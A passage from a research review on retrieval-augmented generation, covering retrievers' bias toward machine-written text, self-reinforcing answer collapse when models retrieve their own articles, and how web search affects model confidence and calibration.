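Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, investigated which part of training causes the bias. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets, each with machine-written twins, and measured the human share of the top five results minus the machine share, giving higher positions more weight. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels ranked machine text higher on every dataset, with scores from −0.01 to −0.34. In a corpus where every page has a twin, these scores mean that machine text took about 50% to 67% of the weighted places. The other eight retrievers, trained on unlabelled text or broader mixtures of data, gave mixed results.

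The team then took three of the retrievers trained on unlabelled text and trained them further on MS MARCO. In 34 of 42 results, the ranking shifted towards machine text. The eight exceptions had all ranked machine text above human text already, as had the three exceptions in Xion and Nejdl's table. Training on MS MARCO seems to move retrievers towards a moderate bias in favour of machine text, whichever kind of text they favoured before.

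A likely reason for this bias is that machine text resembles the passages people mark as relevant. In MS MARCO, those passages have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer, more specific words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to score these traits highly will also score machine text highly, even if people wrote every passage it was trained on. Perplexity may therefore contribute to the bias as one of several traits that the retriever learns from the relevance labels.

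These two traits by themselves explain very little of the variation in relevance scores. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was between −0.02 and −0.03, so perplexity explains at most about 0.1 per cent of the variation. The embeddings provide better evidence. Huang and colleagues averaged the difference between the embeddings of machine-written texts and their human-written counterparts, then did the same for positive and negative documents in MS MARCO. Across the datasets and retrievers they examined, the two average differences pointed in much more similar directions than random vectors would.

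If the labels cause the bias, changing the negatives should change it. Huang and colleagues trained BERT retrievers with three sets of negatives. The average bias was −0.023 when the negatives were passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, so that positives and negatives came from the same kind of text. The bias grew to −0.097 when they added one hard negative per query, a similar-looking passage from the wider collection, and to −0.109 when they used only hard negatives. This order fits the explanation, but the negatives also differed in difficulty, and the least biased retriever was worse at finding relevant pages.

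The bias can also be reduced after training. If *n* is a vector of length one that points from human text towards machine text, the system removes that component from each page embedding *v*:

$$v' = v - \langle v, n\rangle\, n$$

Huang and colleagues estimated *n* from 1,100 pairs of twins, excluding the dataset under test. On five selected datasets, using this estimate cut ANCE's average bias from −0.093 to −0.009, but DRAGON's only from −0.105 to −0.070. It also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 tests with text from a newer model, Qwen3-32B, although the twins used to estimate *n* came from Llama 2. Most of the evidence on source bias still comes from Llama 2 rewrites and small research retrievers, and commercial search engines could behave differently.

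### When synthetic pages accumulate

Comparing human-written pages with machine-written twins isolates the effect of wording, but synthetic pages on the web usually have no human-written twin. Operators can also publish many pages on one question and write them to rank well. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), an early simulation, let machine-written answers accumulate in a corpus over ten rounds. In each round, five language models answered 200 questions from each of four question sets, and the researchers added the answers to the corpus before the next round of retrieval.

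After the first round, machine text made up 20% to 58% of the top five results under BM25, and 81% to 86% under the neural retriever BGE. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. Part of that decline was due to the experiment's design, because each round added more machine-written pages for the same questions. Between the first round and the last, the share of questions with a correct page in the top five fell by about a fifth on the two question sets reported in most detail. The share of questions answered correctly stayed roughly level.

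Chen and colleagues found that the pages retrieved for each question became more uniform over the rounds. In early rounds, many questions had both correct and incorrect pages in the top five. By the tenth, the questions that the models answered correctly almost always had correct pages in the top five, and the questions they got wrong almost never did. The correct pages missing from the top five were therefore mostly ones that the models had not been using anyway. But without them, a system that compares its sources is less likely to notice a disagreement when the answer is wrong.

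Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, controlled the share of synthetic pages directly and used newer models. They took 1,000 questions with reference answers from MS MARCO and collected ten webpages for each through Google's search interface. GPT-5-nano then wrote 20 more pages per question, each based on a random combination of the original ten. They instructed it to write as a specialist in search optimisation and to include distinctive keywords from the originals. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, checked every page against the reference answer. It marked as correct 51.69% of the original pages, 66.79% of the optimised synthetic pages, and 38.44% of the pages in a third, deliberately misleading pool.

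The experiment started with only the ten original pages for each question and added one synthetic page per round for 20 rounds. Either BM25 or GPT-5-nano ranked the pages, and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from the top ten and cited its sources. The results for the optimised pages were:

| Ranker | Round | Synthetic share of pool | Synthetic share of top ten | Synthetic share of citations | Answers correct |
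|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 5 | 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BM25 | 10 | 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| BM25 | 20 | 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 5 | 33% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10 | 50% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 20 | 67% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

In every round after the start, synthetic pages made up a larger share of the top ten than of the pool. The advantage is clearest in round 5, when each question had only five synthetic pages and ten original ones. On average, 4.3 of the five synthetic pages reached the top ten under BM25 and 4.5 under GPT-5-nano, compared with fewer than six of the ten original pages. Synthetic pages made up an even larger share of citations than of the top ten, which could mean that the model was also more likely to cite them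 once they were in its context.

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-5-nano ranker exposed more synthetic text than BM25 in rounds 5 and 10, but BM25's share was about one percentage point higher in round 20. Yu and colleagues nonetheless write that the GPT-5-nano ranker consistently exposed more. BM25's result also differs from Dai and colleagues' test, where it tended to rank human text higher. The keywords probably explain this difference, since BM25 rewards rare words that match the query and GPT-5-nano had instructions to include them. Keyword search therefore offers little protection against pages written to suit it.

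The synthetic share of 80% in round 20 does not measure source bias, because the synthetic pages differed from the originals in accuracy as well as wording. They were correct more often, so a good ranker might well have put them higher without any bias. Adding them raised the share of correct pages in the pool from about 52% to 62%, but the share of correct answers hardly changed, possibly because the synthetic pages mostly repeated information the model could already find in the original ten.

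Models from the GPT-5 family wrote the synthetic pages, answered the questions and judged the results, and one also served as a ranker, so any tendencies they share could have affected several stages. Yu and colleagues do not report checking that people wrote the original webpages. If some were already machine-written, the true synthetic shares were higher than the table shows. The experiment did not measure confidence, so it cannot show whether the system's calibration changed when its sources did.

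The two rankers differed much more on the misleading pages. With BM25, these pages took 14.0% of the top-ten places in round 5, 24.3% in round 10 and 19.0% in round 20. With the GPT-5-nano ranker, they never took more than 0.1%. The answering model almost never cited them under either ranker. With BM25, the share of correct answers fell from 68.2% to 65.6% over the 20 rounds, and Yu and colleagues attribute this fall to the misleading pages. But with the GPT-5-nano ranker, the share fell by 1.8 points in the first five rounds, when almost no misleading pages reached the top ten. Ordinary variation between runs could therefore explain much of the 2.6-point fall with BM25.

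## Experiments on weighing: which documents the model relies on

In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, synthetic pages made up a larger share of the citations than of the top ten, but the answering model may have cited them because they were of better quality. Other researchers have tested more directly what makes a model rely on a document. They put conflicting documents into the context, change one feature, such as the order or the stated author, and count how often the answer or the citation changes.

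A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the whole context and on what the model learned in training. It has no separate step for judging its sources, so a document can gain influence through anything that makes its answer a more probable continuation, including features unrelated to truth.

### When a document contradicts the model

When a retrieved document conflicts with the answer a model would give on its own, the model usually follows the document. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied this conflict with a benchmark called *ClashEval*, which *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) cites as evidence that retrieved documents strongly influence a model's answers. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave models two passages with different answers. On questions where the model's answer without any passages differed from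 both, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B gave that third answer in only 0.9% to 2.6% of cases. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because Tan and colleagues had dropped questions on which the model, shown a single passage, did not take its answer from it.

A newer experiment shows how often following the documents helps. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, asked four open models 2,391 questions with and without five Wikipedia pages. Qwen 3.5 9B answered 40% of the questions (about 956) correctly without the pages. With them, it got 88 of those wrong but correctly answered 1,076 that it had previously missed. The test favours retrieval because Ross and colleagues made sure that at least one page contained the answer, and for 39% of the questions they had to insert that page themselves.

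Parametric knowledge has more influence when the documents disagree with each other. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, asked GPT-3.5 each question five times without documents, then showed it one passage with the true answer and one with a false answer. On questions from MS MARCO, it used the true passage 79% of the time if it had known the answer in all five attempts, 67% if it had known it in some, and 60% if it had never known it. Even the 60% may overstate how well the model chooses without prior knowledge, since GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had invented the false answers and some may have been implausible. Llama 2 followed the same pattern on MS MARCO, but on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, it used the true passage more often when it had never known the answer (75%) than when it had known it in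 some attempts (58%).

### Relevance and position

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024) measured how often a model sided with a paragraph when another paragraph contradicted it. In every model except GPT-4, this win rate correlated strongly with the similarity between the embeddings of the question and the paragraph. The win rate had a weaker correlation with the number of short sequences of words that the paragraph shared with the question, and none with the paragraph's readability or vocabulary size.

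Dense retrievers rank pages by the same kind of similarity, so a page written around a common question can both rank higher and have more influence on the answer. These results are from 2024, and the exception for GPT-4 suggests that the effect on the answer may be smaller in stronger models.

Pages that do not contain the answer can also lower a model's accuracy. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, Qwen answered 87.6% of questions correctly when it saw only the page with the answer, and 81.3% when it saw that page among the other retrieved pages. The accuracy of Mistral Nemo, an older model, fell from 84.8% to 73.9%.

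The order of the documents also affects which one the model relies on. When Chen, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 two passages that were both true or both false, it chose the first one 72% to 75% of the time. Llama 2 did so 55% to 64% of the time. If a system lists documents by rank, this preference could carry a retriever's source bias into the answer.

### Repetition and credibility

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether language models judge a claim by who makes it, as readers on the web often can. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables about a fictional person, organisation or other entity. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and each named an invented source. The models then chose between the two answers. Because the entities and sources were fictional, the models could not use parametric knowledge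 to choose.

Schuster and colleagues measured the effect of a source as the change in the probability of answer *A* when they added the sources' names:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables alone})$$

The results are averages over 7,440 pairs of tables, each in both orders. All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven of them preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and the combined ranking put government first. Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had little effect.

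*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a similar pattern for real news brands in seven models that read images as well as text. The brand and web domain on a page affected the models' credibility ratings, while the author's name and signs of authority almost never had a significant effect. On real screenshots, the New York Times and Reuters scored highest and the Sun lowest. The ranking held in Spanish and Chinese but was much less stable when the request used the word "trust" instead of "credible". A model's ratings may not match its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues also asked their models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when they had to resolve a conflict.

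Repetition easily overrode these preferences. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users, the most and least preferred sources, and added support for the users' answer in different ways:

| Support for the social media answer | Average shift in probability |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points |
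| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

All the models switched to the social media answer when it appeared in two tables, even when both tables came from one user. They kept the government's answer when a single table named two users. This is nearly the opposite of how independent evidence should be weighed, since only two different users could count as two pieces of evidence. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, as did Metales and colleagues' small models, which accepted more false claims after identical reprints.

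Repeated copies seem to matter mainly when pages conflict. Ross and colleagues gave models either one or five copies of the page with the answer, and no other pages. Accuracy changed by less than half a point for Qwen and Llama 3.1, and fell by four points for Mistral Nemo. The test did not measure confidence, which could rise with repetition even when the answer stays the same.

In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to judge the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Fine-tuning worked better when they trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities with and without repeated tables and also told it to consider credibility. For a conflict between a government agency and social media, this cut the shift from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

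The models also rarely treated a conflict as unresolvable. Schuster and colleagues repeated the comparison of sources with a third option, "Can't be answered". When the tables named no sources, nothing in the context showed which fact was right, yet eight of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 10%.

In this artificial setting, the models picked an answer without reasoning first. The repeated tables were also identical, so the experiment did not test whether models count a rewritten table as a repetition.

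### Generated text against retrieved text

Tan and colleagues tested machine-written passages against human-written ones. For each question, a model such as GPT-4 wrote one background passage, and a retriever supplied another from Wikipedia. They kept the questions on which exactly one passage led the model to the right answer, then showed the model both passages in random order.

GPT-4 answered 91% of the questions from Natural Questions correctly when the machine-written passage was the right one, but only 18% when the Wikipedia passage was. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models showed the same pattern. The 18% applies only to the selected cases in which the two passages conflicted, and for GPT-4, Wikipedia alone was right for about 6% of the original questions.

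The preference extended to passages written by other models. When GPT-3.5 was given a passage by Llama 2 13B and one from Wikipedia, and neither matched its parametric knowledge, it followed the generated passage 67% of the time and the Wikipedia passage 15%. But the preference was usually somewhat stronger for passages the model had written itself.

Tan and colleagues found two likely causes. The generated passages resembled the questions more closely, and the bias was larger where this difference was larger. They were also complete, whereas the retriever had cut Wikipedia articles into pieces of about 100 words, which often broke off in the middle of an explanation. To test completeness, the researchers let the model write longer passages and cut them to the length of the Wikipedia ones. They measured the bias as

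$$\text{DiffGR} = \frac{\rho_{\text{gen}} - \rho_{\text{ret}}}{\rho_{\text{gen}} + \rho_{\text{ret}}}$$

where *ρ*_gen is the share of answers that match the generated passage and *ρ*_ret the share that match the retrieved one. For Llama 2 13B on Natural Questions, cutting the passages at the end of a sentence reduced this from 0.61 to 0.26. Among answers that matched either passage, the share that followed the generated one fell from 80% to 63%. For GPT-3.5 it fell from 88% to 74%. Much of the bias therefore came from the way the retrieval system had divided the human text, and a system that retrieves whole sections might reduce it.

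Chen, Jin and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 paraphrase human passages instead of writing new ones. When both versions were true, the models showed no general preference for their own text. When a model's paraphrase contained a false answer and the human original was true, the models used the human passage 67% to 81% of the time.

The two results are consistent if a model's choice depends on the purpose for which a passage was written. A paraphrase keeps the structure of the original and answers the question no more directly. Chen, Jin and colleagues also had the models write passages from the question and its answer, which is closer to what Tan and colleagues did. GPT-3.5 chose these passages 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. Llama 2 chose them 38% and 57% of the time, so the effect was not universal. Each figure is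 based on only 100 passages.

Their finding of no self-preference has a weakness. When both passages contained the same answer, the researchers had to ask the model which one it had used. Its reply may not show what it relied on, since Khan and Bhuyan's planted words showed that a model's citation can change while its answer stays the same. Some self-preference also appeared when both passages were false, with GPT-3.5 choosing its own version over the human one 64% of the time on Natural Questions.

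Ross and colleagues provide more recent evidence that machine wording alone has little effect. When Llama 3.3 70B paraphrased all five pages, the accuracy of the four models changed by less than one point. Question-focused summaries at 2% of the pages' length also kept accuracy within 2.3 points. Accuracy fell sharply only when a method removed the answer from the text. But Ross and colleagues changed all five pages in the same way, so the models never saw machine text alongside human text. Their result shows that models can use both equally well, but not which one they follow when the two conflict.

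### What a label changes

A model can also learn who wrote a document from a label. In the Leiden doctoral thesis *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) gave GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B ten passages per question, only one of which contained the answer. A note such as "written by Human" or "written by LLM" followed each passage. The models had to answer and cite the passages they used. Abolghasemi then compared correct labels with swapped ones.

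In one test, Llama 3 had paraphrased the passage containing the answer, and people had written the others. When each passage was correctly labeled as human-written or machine-written, 45% of the citations in Llama 3's answers were to the paraphrased passage. When the labels were swapped, the share rose to 57%.

The strongest evidence comes from a test in which Abolghasemi changed only the labels. All ten passages were human text, and either the right passage or the other nine were labelled as human-written. Llama 3's citations were correct 57% of the time when the right passage had the human label and 46% when the others had it. For GPT-4, the figures were 69% and 66%. Across two question sets, three models and both kinds of text, the human label raised the share of correct citations by 3 to 15 percentage points. Replacing "Human" with invented personal names made the difference smaller in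 10 of 12 comparisons, but the difference always favoured the passages with human names.

The labels changed the citations much more than the answers. On Natural Questions, with identical text, the share of correct answers moved by at most 2.4 points, sometimes against the human label. A label may therefore change which sources a reader sees without changing what the answer is based on. All three models are now old, and the prompt told them that some documents were human and others machine-written, which may have drawn more attention to the labels than a byline on an ordinary webpage would.

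Abolghasemi's unlabelled tests help to separate the effect of labels from the effect of style. Llama 3, which had written all the paraphrases, had slightly higher citation precision when the right passage was written by a person and the others were paraphrased (54%) than in the reverse case (49%). GPT-4 and Mistral showed the same tendency. The three models showed no preference for machine style in faithful paraphrases, even though Llama 3 had written them.

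This helps explain why models can favour machine-written text and still favour a human label. The label describes the source, and models may have learned from their training data that people tend to trust human authors more, though Abolghasemi leaves the cause open. The text's content also influences models, for example through how directly it answers the question. A page that a model wrote to answer a question can therefore lose some influence if it is labelled as machine-written but gain more from its content. Without a label, it keeps the whole advantage, and a human byline might increase it.

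### When a model retrieves its own answers

Druck and Smith simulated what happens when people publish a model's answers and the same model later retrieves them. They used 1,019 questions, divided into entity questions, which require comparing named things ("Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?"), and editorial questions, which require advice or explanation ("How can I improve my personal branding?"). For each question, they collected at least five pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in January 2026.

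In each round, the model answered the question ten times from the pages in its context. It then expanded one or more of these answers into an online article, having been told not to change the answer. The article became a source for later rounds. Druck and Smith shuffled the pages each time and removed their web addresses, so neither a fixed position nor a well-known domain could explain the results.

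The simulations took three forms. In Replace All, new articles replaced every page after each round. In Replace One, a single article replaced one original page per round. In Search, the most realistic, one article per round joined a pool that still contained the original pages, and a search tool selected the ten most relevant excerpts. The simulations ran for up to 10, 20 and 30 rounds, respectively.

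For entity questions, a round counted as collapsed if all ten answers named exactly the same things. For editorial questions, GPT-5.2 compared ten of the 45 possible pairs of answers, and the round counted as collapsed if GPT-5.2 classified all ten pairs as paraphrases. The second test is looser because if one answer differed from the other nine, a random sample of ten pairs would miss it about 8% of the time.

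| Simulation | Model | Questions | Runs | Collapsed at start | Collapsed at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | Entity | 101 | 3.0% | 88.1% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | Entity | 101 | 3.0% | 88.1% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Entity | 60 | 1.7% | 91.7% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | Entity | 60 | 3.3% | 80.0% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | Entity | 101 | 2.0% | 77.2% |
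| Search | GPT-5.2 | Entity | 742 | 7.0% | 73.9% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | Editorial | 57 | 31.6% | 75.4% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | Editorial | 102 | 7.8% | 83.3% |

Across all 1,528 runs, including several smaller groups that the table omits, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. The starting rates imply that in about 8% of the runs the answers were already uniform before any self-authored page appeared, so the rate rose from roughly 8% to 80%.

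Much of the effect came early. After GPT-5.2 Chat had received a single self-authored page, 22.8% of the entity questions in Replace One had collapsed, compared with 28.7% in Replace All, where every page was self-authored by then.

The answers became more alike, and their content also changed. In the Twitch example, the streamer xQc appeared in half of the first ten answers and in all ten by round 5, while Ninja, who had appeared often, disappeared. When Druck and Smith ran this question nine times, different streamers remained in the answers each time. What the answers agreed on by the end of a run therefore depended partly on which earlier answers happened to become articles, but a confidence score based on agreement would still have been close to its maximum.

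As a control, Druck and Smith ran the simulation without adding self-authored pages. They report, without giving figures, that the answers did not collapse and varied only as much as random sampling would explain. The control makes it unlikely that repeated questioning alone caused the collapse. It does not show what would have happened if they had added a similar article by a person or another model.

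### Whether this is self-preference

To find out why a single page had so much influence, Druck and Smith examined the citations in round 2 of Replace One, when one self-authored page competed with the remaining originals. They used GPTZero, an AI-text detector, to classify the originals as human-written or AI-written. Self-authored pages had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for AI-written originals and 7.4% for human-written ones. These rates appear to be each page's average share of the citations, since the rates for one self-authored page and seven or eight originals would add up to about 100%.

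The small gap between 9.4% and 7.4% suggests that AI authorship in general had little effect. The results for entity questions also suggest this, since only about 3% of these questions had collapsed before the first self-authored page appeared, even though the detector estimated that about 40% of their original pages were already AI-written.

Self-authored pages might have been cited more often because they were better sources. GPT-5.2 rated every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and the self-authored ones scored higher on most of them, with the largest gap, 1.23 points, on how directly they answered the question. Druck and Smith therefore compared only pages with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance. The citation rate was 38.2% for the 75 self-authored pages in this group and 13.3% for the 118 original pages.

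They also fitted a regression that included all eight ratings, *q*₁ to *q*₈:

$$\text{citation rate} = \beta_0 + 0.26\,\text{self} - 0.01\,\text{AI} + \sum_{j=1}^{8}\beta_j q_j$$

Here "self" is 1 for a self-authored page, and "AI" is 1 for an original page that the detector classed as AI-written; both are 0 otherwise. Self-authorship raised the citation rate by 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 23 to 29). AI writing as such had no significant effect.

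Druck and Smith interpret this as self-bias, meaning that the model favors its own answers in its own style. They acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the style. The model may have favored the page because it agreed with the answer the model was about to give, whoever wrote it. Style could explain the result only if a page with the same content in different words received fewer citations, and they did not test such a page.

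A simpler explanation, which their ratings may not capture, is that the self-authored page was a summary of its competitors, organised around the exact question. The model had written its first answer from all the original pages, and the article expanded that answer. The page could therefore support almost every sentence of the next answer, whereas each original could support only some of them. No original page had been written this way, so a score of 5 for directness did not make the two kinds of page equivalent. This explanation would fit the results of Tan and colleagues and of Chen, Jin and colleagues, in which models favoured passages written for the question. It would also fit Druck and Smith's observation that the answers collapsed less often when the search tool returned smaller excerpts.

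Druck and Smith list as future work an experiment that would help to decide between these explanations. A second model would write an article from its own answer to the same question. If the first model cited this article about as often as its own, the cause would be the article's coverage of the question. If it cited its own much more often, self-preference would be more likely. Tan and colleagues' older results suggest that both causes may contribute, since their models favoured passages by other models but usually favoured their own slightly more.

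Collapse may not require self-preference. Druck and Smith compared ten pages with the ten answers based on them and found that a name was usually mentioned in more answers than pages. A name that appeared in about five of the pages was already near its maximum in the answers. If the answers become pages, common names become more common in each round and rare ones disappear. The same process could occur with articles by several models, or by people who use a model to draft a list.

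The choice of questions limits what the simulations imply for accuracy. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because the answers to these should be uniform from the start. Most of the remaining questions, such as those about the best streamers or video games, have no single right answer. The experiment therefore shows a loss of variety but cannot show whether a model would come to repeat a false answer or how its stated confidence would change. The Search simulation also added no new human-written pages, which would normally slow this loss.

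Druck and Smith work at Graphite, a firm that tracks how AI systems respond to prompts and which brands appear in their answers. Its clients have a commercial interest in influencing those answers, so the firm benefits from attention to the subject. They have published their raw data, so others could check the collapse rates and reanalyse the citations. Replicating the study with factual questions and articles from several models would be more informative than repeating the same design more times.

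## Experiments on confidence: what retrieval does to calibration

Druck and Smith showed that a model's answers can become uniform when it retrieves its own articles, but they did not ask the model how sure it was. Other researchers have measured how retrieval affects confidence when nobody has deliberately added synthetic text, and their results conflict.

Retrieval can raise accuracy and confidence together, so its effect on calibration depends on which rises more. If a system is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy:

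$$\text{ECE} = \overline{\text{conf}} - \text{acc} \;\le\; 1 - \text{acc}$$

Suppose search raises mean confidence from 70% to 90%. If accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.10 despite the higher confidence. If accuracy rises only to 60%, the ECE increases to 0.30. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, a system that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10 points on average.

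The experiments with live web search did not record who had written the pages, so some of their sources were probably synthetic already.

### Web search on factual questions

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, asked four commercial models 783 questions about facts that predated their training cutoffs, such as who led an organisation in a given year. Each model answered once with web search disabled and once with it available, and stated its confidence from 0 to 1 both times. The results in the revised version come from August 2026:

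| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | ECE without | ECE with | Brier without | Brier with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Kale concludes that search made all four models systematically overconfident, but if so, the figures cannot all be right. Because 90.7% of GPT-5's answers were correct, overconfidence could give it an ECE of at most 0.093, but the reported value is 0.17. The Brier scores are even harder to explain. Claude Sonnet's wrong answers could contribute at most 0.132 to its score of 0.41, so most of the score would have to come from underconfidence in right answers.

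One possible explanation is that the calibration figures cover only the questions on which a model searched. Each model decided whether to search, up to twice per question. GPT-5 searched on 655 of the 783 questions and Claude Sonnet on 602, with accuracies of about 80% and 77% on these. Restricting the figures to these questions would make the two models' ECEs possible, but not their Brier scores. The counts also conflict with the accuracy figures, since they imply that GPT-5 got at least 418 questions wrong without search, while an accuracy of 75.5% leaves only about 192.

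The models chose whether to search, which also affects what the comparison means. GPT-5 was right 92% of the time when it did not search, 85% after one search and 71% after two, presumably because it searched more on questions it found hard. If the "with search" figures cover only searched questions, they describe a harder set than the figures without search. If they cover all 783 questions, the two sets match, but about a sixth of GPT-5's answers involved no search, so the test measures the effect of having search available. Either way, the result is a reason to suspect that search inflates confidence, but the effect sizes in the table are unreliable.

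Kale also asked 288 questions whose answers had changed after the training cutoffs, so the models had to search. Accuracy was only 61% to 71%. The models did not state their confidence on these questions, although calibration after a search matters most when the model cannot rely on what it already knows.

### Search tools and code tools

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked whether using any tool makes a model overconfident or only search does. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning to use it. The tool was search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics.

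Their measure was the model's mean confidence in its wrong answers:

$$\text{MCIP} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} p_i$$

Here *W* is the set of questions the model got wrong in all three set-ups, and *p_i* is its confidence in its answer to question *i*. The arrows in the table go from no tool to instructions to training.

| Questions | Tool | Accuracy | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
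| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% → 34.3% → 43.1% | 0.879 → 0.901 → 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% → 22.4% → 27.4% | 0.859 → 0.911 → 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% → 4.4% → 18.2% | 0.968 → 0.915 → 0.868 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% → 48.6% → 77.0% | 0.971 → 0.913 → 0.890 |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while code lowered it. Differences in question difficulty cannot explain these changes, because *W* contains the same questions in every set-up.

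A model's calibration can improve even as it becomes more confident in its wrong answers. Without tools, the model answered 15.5% of the Natural Questions correctly. If it was about as confident in the rest of its answers as in those in *W*, it was overconfident by roughly 72 points. After training with search, its ECE was 0.528, or about 53 points. On this estimate, search improved calibration even though the model became more confident in its mistakes, because accuracy rose much more than confidence. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives 67 points without tools, compared with an ECE of 0.699 after training, so calibration there hardly changed.

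Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference between the tools to feedback. Faulty code often stops with an error message, which is evidence that something went wrong. A search nearly always returns pages, whether or not they answer the question, and the model may take their presence alone as support for its answer. It may also treat having searched as sufficient checking, or mistake words shared with the question for evidence. This explanation fits how retrievers work, since they rank whatever pages they have and return the top ten even when none contains the answer.

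The explanation is plausible but untested. The two tools were also used on different tasks, so some of the contrast could come from differences between mathematics and factual questions. An experiment could test the explanation by giving the model a search tool that reports when it has found nothing relevant. If the lack of failure signals causes the overconfidence, such reports should reduce it.

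### Confidence after long searches

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two larger open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are deliberately hard to find on the web. After a long series of searches, each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. When DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a confidence of 90% to 94%, 53% of its answers were right, and gpt-oss-120b did no better in that range.

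The experiment had no condition without search, so it cannot show that searching caused the overconfidence. The instructions may have contributed, since they told the models to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they could not find one.

Confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones. Below 70% confidence, almost no answers were right. Above 95% confidence, accuracy was more than double the overall average, which was about 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

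Ou and colleagues put this to use by having a model start again whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, up to ten times. gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 33.8% on a single attempt to 52.1%, with an average of 3.8 attempts per question. A majority vote over ten attempts reached only 47.5%, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain. Developers can therefore use such confidence scores when they have many answers to compare, but a reader who sees a single answer at 92% confidence has no way of knowing that such answers are right only about half the time.

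### Cases in which search seems to help

The largest reported benefit comes from Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many statements in its reports with the experts' level of confidence, from low to very high. The researchers removed the labels from 300 such statements and asked models to restore them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label 48.7% of the time without search and 89.3% with it.

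The models judged how sure the experts were, not how likely their own answers were to be right, so this is not calibration in the usual sense. The IPCC also prints each label at the end of the sentence it applies to, so a search for the sentence could turn up the label. Lacombe and colleagues do not report checking for this. They show that a model with search can report expert confidence far more accurately, which is useful to a reader with a question about climate science, but they provide little evidence on whether search helps a model judge its own answers.

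Forecasting avoids the problem of looking up the label, provided the search tool hides everything published after the forecast date. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models predict the outcomes of 150 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Each model forecast every outcome at five points in the life of the market, with and without search, for 15,000 forecasts in total. The models could not see the market price, which served as the benchmark:

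$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{market}}}$$

A Brier skill score (BSS) above zero means that the model beat the market. Search raised the overall score of all ten models, by 0.14 to 0.59. The effect varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Models that search helped | Average change in BSS |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics | 10 of 10 | +0.96 |
| Sports | 10 of 10 | +0.39 |
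| Financial markets | 5 of 10 | +0.07 |
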